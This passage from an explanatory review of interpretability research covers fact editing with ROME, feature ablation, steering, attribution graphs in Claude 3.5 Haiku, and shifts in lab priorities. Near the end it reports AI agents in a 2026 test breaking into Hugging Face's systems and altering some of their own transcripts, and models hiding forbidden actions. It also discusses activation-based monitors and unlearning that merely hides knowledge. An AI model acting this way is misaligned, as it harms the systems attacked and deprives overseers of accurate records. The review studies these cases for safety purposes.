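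The researchers compared ROME with fine-tuning (further training) on 7,500 false facts. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL preferred the false answer to the true one, and how often it still preferred the true answer for similar subjects that the edit should not affect.

| Method | False answer preferred | Same, after rewording | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
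| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with small changes only | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits also generalised best when made in the middle layers at the subject's last token, where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model stored its facts there.

### Tracing a fact and choosing where to edit it

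That comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, it should also predict which layer is best to edit for each fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already knew. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, then used ROME at nine different layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

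How well an edit worked was almost unrelated to the tracing result. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The layer edited explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure needs careful interpretation because most of the variation probably comes from the last layer. ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested, which left little for tracing to explain. The last layer is also at a disadvantage because no attention heads come after it, so a change at the subject's position usually can't reach the end of the prompt.

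But Hase and colleagues found much the same when they scored edits by how well they carried over to rewordings or left similar subjects unchanged. They also tried other editing methods, including fine-tuning, and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these experiments the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It was most clearly related to edit success when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise in the subject, which is almost the same as the task used in tracing.

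Tracing can correctly locate a fact in some layers even if editing a different layer changes the model's answer, because the residual stream sums the layers' outputs. Suppose the MLP blocks in layers 5 to 9 each add 1 to the logit of "Seattle", and nothing favours "Paris". If an edit makes the block in layer 15 add 8 to the logit of "Paris", the answer changes to "Paris", although the original fact is still in layers 5 to 9. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some of them happen to do so.

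Meng and colleagues conjectured that any middle MLP block could store any fact equally well, citing evidence that a transformer's layers can be reordered with little effect. Hase and colleagues cite evidence that arbitrary reordering does great damage, which makes it surprising that edits work in so many places, and they leave the question open. If the conjecture is right, ROME's success at a middle layer is not good evidence that the layer held the original fact.

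Causal tracing helped with choosing which token to edit. It highlighted the last token of the subject, where ROME does work better, on average, than at other tokens. But it was a poor guide to the layer for a particular fact, and some later researchers have stopped using it to choose one. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests methods for editing a model's moral judgements, applied ROME at its software's default layer without causal tracing. Work on neurons also suggests that searching for a single location was mistaken, since Shone and Dunlap report that models recall facts through several paths.

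### Removing what a classifier should ignore

Deleting something that a model already uses is a more direct test of localisation than inserting something new. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) ran such a test in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million weights, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier learned to rely on gender, which was enough to label the training examples correctly.

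The researchers traced a circuit for the classifier's decisions, made of 67 features that sparse autoencoders had learned. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 of the features irrelevant to a person's profession, and set those to zero. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

| Version of the classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Profession accuracy in the worst group |
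|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 "neurons" removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Guessing would score 50% on either gender or profession. The edit brought the classifier's accuracy on gender close to that level, so it removed nearly all of the reliance on gender, and accuracy on profession rose. Retraining on the biased data didn't bring the reliance back. The edited classifier performed nearly as well as one trained on balanced data, although the people choosing the features had never seen balanced data and had only read what the features responded to. This is good evidence that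 their descriptions of the features were broadly right.

The comparison with neurons is less informative than it looks, because Marks and colleagues, like Hanna and colleagues, use "neuron" to mean an entry in a vector such as the residual stream, not a hidden unit inside an MLP block. Marks and colleagues also tested only one classifier on a very small model, and didn't measure whether removing the 55 features harmed Pythia's other abilities.

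### Editing weights by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues made a different kind of edit to the 67-million-weight model whose matrices they had decomposed. They used what they had learned about individual pieces of the weights to rewrite by hand the part of its computation involved in predicting emotions. They describe the result as a proof of concept that such edits can be predictable.

Someone who knows what a piece u vᵀ reads (v) and what it writes (u) can edit it by hand, replacing u with a different vector so that the same trigger leads to a different result. ROME's update is also a single piece of this form, but ROME constructs it to produce a chosen answer and adds it to the matrix. The hand edit relies on pieces that the decomposition found in the model, so its success is better evidence of how the model was already organised.

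An edit to the weights can also be less specific to a location than it seems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, re-examined a widely discussed case in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, made a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, better at mathematics by changing its weights without training. Astra found that Qwen often got stuck repeating itself, so it wrote short texts with and without repetition and used them to find a direction in the activations that separated the two. It then altered MLP output matrices at selected places to push activations along that direction.

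Wang, Hsu and colleagues show that this is equivalent to steering, in which researchers add a vector to a model's activations while it runs. The algebra is simple for an edit that adds one piece u vᵀ to a matrix W:

(W + u vᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u.

The edited matrix adds a push along u to its old output, and the strength of the push depends on the current activation x. Training the part that sets the strength improved the result further. The direction Astra used concerned repetition, so the better mathematics scores do not show that Astra had found where Qwen does mathematics.

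### Steering with neurons

A neuron works much like a steering vector, since its output is always a multiple of one fixed vector. Shone and Dunlap tested whether these vectors could be used to control a model directly. An AI agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons using the passages that activated them most, automated descriptions, and what the J-lens showed about their outputs. The chosen vectors steered models about as well as vectors from trained methods, which require labelled examples or a learned dictionary of features.

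This is good evidence that people can predict a neuron's effect from what it writes, but weaker evidence about what the neuron does in normal operation. When researchers add a neuron's vector to the stream, they bypass the conditions that usually activate it, and the model might normally get the same signal from many other neurons. Switching the neuron off in ordinary text would test whether the model depends on it.

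Matching trained steering methods is also a modest standard. *AxBench*, a benchmark for such methods, found that asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked better on two Gemma 2 models than every existing steering method it tested. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) reports that steering vectors are effective on average, but that their effects vary between inputs and are unreliable for many behaviours. Hewitt, whose single vector steered a model towards four tasks, advises researchers to expect that a network may process any intervention in a complicated way, and to rely on strong evaluations.

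### Removing a whole ability

If an ability had its own separate parts, researchers could remove them and leave everything else working. One researcher tried this for computer code in OPT and Galactica, two families of language models from Meta. The researcher ranked MLP neurons by how much more often they were active on code than on general text, removed the highest-ranked ones, and repeated the process. After each round, the researcher measured how well the model could still predict both kinds of text. On the scale used, 0% means the two abilities declined together, and 100% means one vanished before the other declined at all.

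Larger models scored about 65–75% and smaller ones 45–65%. Separating Python from code in general was much harder, with scores of about 20–35% for larger models and 0–20% for smaller ones. MLP neurons seemed more task-specific than attention heads. The scores are rough, because the scale doesn't account for what random pruning would achieve, and a neuron that is often active on code may not be important for it. Still, the pattern fits the ablations by cognitive domain, where broad kinds of task depended on partly separate neurons. Closely related abilities seem to overlap too much for this method to separate them.

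Unlearning methods use further training to make a model forget something, such as hazardous knowledge, while keeping its other abilities. Researchers usually consider unlearning successful if the model can no longer answer questions on the subject. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of publicly available unlearned models with those of the originals, and found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

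A model can lose an ability because an edit destroyed the parts that provide it, or because the edit stopped those parts from affecting the output. The difference matters for localisation as well as for safety. Accuracy falls in both cases, so researchers who looked only at which weights had changed might mistake the parts that suppress the ability for the parts that provide it.

### Which of the four claims an edit supports

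A successful edit can support the claim that a task causally depends on certain parts of a model, but deletion supports it better than insertion does. When Marks and colleagues removed features related to gender, the classifier stopped using gender, so it had depended on something those features carried. When ROME writes a new fact into a layer, the result shows that later layers respond to that layer's output, but the model may never have depended on the layer for the old fact.

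The third claim, that a set of parts forms a module, requires evidence that other abilities survive, and researchers have to ask why they do. ROME usually leaves similar subjects unaffected, but its formula is designed to limit the change to keys that resemble the chosen one, so much of its precision could come from the design of the edit, even if the network has no separate parts for different facts. The classifier experiment is better evidence of separation, because setting a feature to zero does not protect the features that detect a profession in this way. However, it tested the separation in only one direction and on one pair of properties.

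No edit described here establishes the fourth claim, that the division is the network's own. ROME worked at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, so a successful edit at one layer does not distinguish that layer from the others.

A failed edit is just as hard to interpret. The researchers may have found the right part but changed it too little, or in a way that later layers cannot use. Other parts may hold the same information or take over, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. The edit may also act at a token position from which its effect cannot reach the output, which is probably why ROME did worse in GPT-J's last layer. A failure is evidence against a localisation only if the same kind of edit works on parts whose function is already known, and if the edit still fails with the likely backups disabled.

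## How far do the methods reach in the largest models?

Researchers have applied interpretability methods to models of very different sizes. The table lists some of the main work by the number of weights in the model.

| Weights | Model | What researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| 67 million | A four-layer language model | Split its weight matrices into simple pieces |
| 124 million | GPT-2 small | Found twenty circuits for one task with only 11 edges common to all |
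| Up to 4 billion | Five models from three families | Traced a circuit for each example and measured consistency and specificity |
| 24 to 123 billion | Six models from four families | Interfered with the top neurons for 46 tasks and compared the damage |
| 70 billion | Chinchilla | Studied the components that answer multiple-choice questions |
| Not published | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Traced graphs of learned features for single prompts |
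| Up to trillions | Kimi K3 and others | Audited individual neurons |

The best evidence for modules comes from models with 24 to 123 billion weights, so larger models have not always given weaker results. But the searches for rival circuits, which test whether a division reflects the network's own structure, used much smaller models. For the very largest models, Cammarata reports results similar to the audit of Qwen3-32B and leaves the details to a companion paper. This kind of audit describes neurons one at a time, so even a complete one would not show which neurons work together or which tasks depend on them.

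### An early test on Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They assumed the model could identify the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and studied how it then found that answer's letter.

The usual methods still worked. The researchers measured what each component contributed to the output, looked at where heads attended and patched activations, and found a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks that produced the answer. Some of the heads attended to the letter of the correct option and raised its logit.

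Explaining how these heads selected the letter was harder. The researchers could compress the heads' queries, keys and values into far fewer dimensions without hurting performance on ordinary questions. The compressed queries and keys seemed to represent an option's place in the list, such as "second item". But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random labels, they found that this was only part of the explanation and did not fully generalise.

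### How to build an attribution graph

Two years later, Anthropic researchers developed a method for tracing finer parts in a model the company was selling. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how learned features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt.

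The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's MLP blocks. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP block in that layer and every later one. If xₗ is the stream at layer l, the strengths of that layer's features are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

where Eₗ is a learned matrix and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The imitation of the MLP output at layer l adds up what all the features up to that layer write there:

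ŷₗ = Σ Dₖₗ aₖ, summed over layers k = 1 to l

A replacement model uses the transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks and keeps the original attention heads. In a small 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so the test excluded the easiest tokens.

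A replacement that differs from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add error terms, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct at each layer and position. They also freeze the attention weights, and the divisors in the rescaling steps, at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make even a useless transcoder match.

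Freezing these quantities makes the connections simple to calculate. The input to any feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution is

(strength of the earlier feature) × (weight of the connection).

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with strength 3 and a connection of weight 0.4 adds 1.2 to the input of a "say Austin" feature. If a "capital" feature adds 0.9 and an error term adds 0.3, the total input is 2.4, and the eighth that comes from the error term is unexplained.

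Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the last automatic step is pruning. The researchers take the size of each contribution as a share of all the inputs to its target and put the shares in a matrix A. The total influence of every node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two steps, A³ paths of three, and so on. A path whose two steps have shares of 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. Keeping only the nodes and connections with the most influence on the output typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the share of behaviour explained by 20%. People then read what is left, label the features and group those that play similar roles.

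### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

In the graph for "rabbit", some of the most important features were active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound "it" fed into features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features fed into others that promoted "rabbit" at the end of the line.

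The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" at each position in turn, which changed the final word only at the line break. Across 25 other poems, they planted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the planted word 70% of the time.

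These interventions are good evidence that the model can choose a line's last word in advance and write towards it, but not that it usually does. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words. The experiment also locates the plan at a position in the text, but not in particular neurons or attention heads.

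### Separate paths for addition

The graphs also give some evidence of a division of labour within a single task. When Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer and another finds its last digit, and together they give 95. The second path includes a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table. It responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5.

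Ameisen and colleagues suppressed each path separately. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path, left the estimate of size mostly intact and changed the answer to 98. Suppressing the low-precision features for the two numbers disrupted the estimate but not the last-digit path. This is a double dissociation between two parts of one calculation. The last digit of 98 is what adding 9 to 9 would give, but suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 plus 6 would predict.

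The same 6-and-9 feature was also active in texts that contain no sums. One was a list of references, where the model had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the answer is 1995. Replacing the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Earlier comparisons of circuits could only suggest that tasks share an operation, but here the researchers knew what the shared feature computed and used that knowledge to predict a particular wrong answer in another context.

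### How much the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The transcoder was also less accurate on the larger model, even with three times as many features. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model, with 10 million features, and 21.7% for Haiku, with 30 million. An average of 88 features were active per token in the smaller model and 235 in Haiku.

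Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph they can interpret. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that can be traced back to the words of the prompt. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. The replacement score is lower because the unexplained share grows with each step in a path. If each step is 80% explained, a path of three steps is only about half explained.

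Pruning lowers completeness further. On a prompt for an acronym, the completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the 55 nodes kept by the default setting, and 0.58 with 27 nodes, few enough to take in at a glance.

The graphs may also describe a mechanism that the original model does not use. To check this, the researchers disturbed the corrected replacement model and the original in the same way and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew quickly over later layers. In more encouraging tests of individual predictions, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model.

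Even if a graph's predictions are good, it can mislead about which layers of the original network perform a computation. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them all with features in layer 1, because its features can write to many layers. The shorter path is much easier to read, but the cross-layer graph no longer shows the "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other, as they did in the layer-by-layer version.

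### Adding attention, and moving to open models

Freezing attention leaves out why a head attends where it does, which is sometimes the main thing to explain. Haiku can complete a story about "Aunt Sally" by finding the earlier "Aunt" and copying the word after it. Its attribution graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended there. The method failed on multiple-choice questions for the same reason. Asked when the Second World War ended, the model chose "B", and the graph traced the answer to the letter B without showing how the model identified the option beside it, 1945, as correct.

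Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended attribution graphs to cover attention computation. Their method divides an attention score among pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is about 55,000 for a single score when 235 features are active at each position.

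At Anthropic, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) later used pairs of this kind in *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* to study why Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. Haiku got all 129 of their two-option questions right on their own, but only 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first. Key-side features that detected harm interacted with a query-side refusal feature and lowered certain heads' attention to the correct answer. In a strong causal test, suppressing that refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93%. The study explains more than the first attribution graphs of such questions did, but it covers one behaviour in one model, and the researchers present it as preliminary.

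People outside Anthropic can now make graphs for some open models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public software library, and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, hosts an interface for it. Neuronpedia lists support for Gemma 2 2B, a Llama model with 1 billion weights and Qwen3 4B. It also reports that the research group EleutherAI has released a separate library. Outside researchers can therefore check the method on these models, though all three are far smaller than the best current ones.

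### Computing cost and human labour

Patching every connection separately quickly becomes impractical as models grow. Chinchilla has 80 layers of 64 heads and 5,200 components in total, with about 13.4 million connections between them, roughly 1,200 times as many as GPT-2 small. Each test also runs a model with more than 500 times as many weights. Testing every connection would therefore take over half a million times as much computation as it does in GPT-2 small.

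Gradient methods avoid most of this computation, which let Han and colleagues score every MLP neuron on 46 tasks in a model with 123 billion weights. Training a transcoder also takes a lot of computation, but Ameisen and colleagues say that this is done in advance, and that researchers can then trace as many prompts as they like.

The time people need to read the graphs is harder to reduce. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained reader can often spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, before any follow-up tests. At an hour and a half per graph, reading the graphs for 1,000 prompts from each of those 46 tasks would take 69,000 hours, or nearly 40 years of full-time work.

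AI systems could do much of the reading, but their explanations need checking, as do people's. Even for addition, where Ameisen and colleagues could test a feature on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, they found that they had mislabelled many features when they first judged them from ordinary text. For example, they had thought the 6-and-9 feature responded to any sum ending in 5. They also tried to group features automatically, but found no method good enough to replace grouping by hand.

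The post *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes an attempt to automate circuit interpretation on Gemma 2 2B. The attempt covers only short factual prompts, and the post makes no claim about larger models or long chains of reasoning. Methods that describe activations in sentences may be easier to automate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave their method of this kind to AI agents that had to find out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. Those agents did better than agents without it, which shows that the descriptions contain useful clues.

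### From one prompt to the whole model

More graphs would not necessarily explain the whole network. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became narrower as the transcoder grew. Twelve graphs might therefore show twelve different sets of features even if the model produced the word in the same way each time.

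Pruning can hide shared parts as well. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They had put 27 features in groups common to the three languages. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 survived pruning in all three graphs. An intervention gave a clearer answer than these counts. When the researchers replaced the "antonym" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the language of each prompt, although the swap needed six times the features' normal strength.

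Researchers can instead read the transcoder's weights directly, since these stay the same for every prompt. However, many of the weights connect features that are never active together. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together makes the strongest connections easier to interpret, but it tends to miss cases where one feature prevents another from becoming active.

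The direct approach worked best for addition, where the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 problems, and most of the remaining connections made sense. Because the researchers chose the features by task, the result maps how the model adds but does not show how separate addition is from the rest of the network.

### Long reasoning and tasks without paired prompts

An attribution graph explains one token. A current model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and as an agent it may also run programs and read the results. Explaining such work would take a graph for each important token. It would also take an account of how each step used the earlier ones, and much of that depends on attention.

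*Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes a case in which evidence from inside a model would have been valuable. In July 2026, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board, but METR found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation" and "interpretability" and found neither. The investigators could not run the main model at all, so the case shows a need for interpretability methods but does not test whether they would have worked.

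Many realistic tasks also lack the paired prompts that patching requires. For example, a request for a business plan has no single correct token to measure, and no small change to the request gives a different correct answer.

Attribution graphs have the advantage of needing only one prompt, but they leave out inactive features, which sometimes matter. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. To find this mechanism, the researchers had to compare a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

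Unusual prompts also cause problems. Haiku refused when someone asked it for malware in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace what led to the refusal.

### How laboratories have responded

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and suit its skills, and it measures progress by experiment. In a passage that Henry quotes, Nanda, Engels and colleagues say that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complex environments and long chains of thought. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,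 Neel Nanda recommends tasks on today's models that can stand in for later safety problems and have checkable results.

Anthropic's team followed a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team's main aim used to be to understand neural networks fully by taking them apart and describing how the parts interact. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but most of the reasons given for the change concern urgency. Newer models can solve more tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Some models have attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and people need to find out why.

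The team also points to tools that have worked better, such as those that translate activations into text. Anthropic already uses these tools in monitors, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main line of defence. Such a monitor can succeed by reading information from the activations, without identifying which parts of the network produced it or whether those parts form a module.

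These changes are only indirect evidence about how networks are organised. Sharkey and colleagues count it as understanding a network's decisions when researchers can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some practical goal. Both teams have turned towards practical goals, but they might have done so even if large models were neatly organised into parts with distinct functions, because finding those parts could still take longer than the teams think they have.

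Cammarata, at Goodfire, draws the opposite conclusion about the ambitious programme. He argues that neurons are already good units. If so, researchers can study a large model directly, and AI agents could examine its neurons and test many explanations. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

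The evidence on whether neurons are good enough is mixed. Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder features with neurons, setting weak neuron activations to zero, and found the features substantially better. Arora and colleagues later obtained small, faithful circuits of neurons with a better attribution method. Using neurons would also remove only some of the obstacles, because neurons don't explain where attention heads attend. Even with a clear description of every neuron, someone would still have to work out how hundreds of thousands of them combine on each token of a long answer.

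Researchers could extend Cammarata's audits to study functional organisation directly. For each of many tasks, they could ablate the most important neurons in a model such as Kimi K3 and measure the damage to every other task. This would apply the test by Han and colleagues to a model roughly ten times larger, and show whether neurons that are easy to describe also fall into groups needed for different kinds of task.
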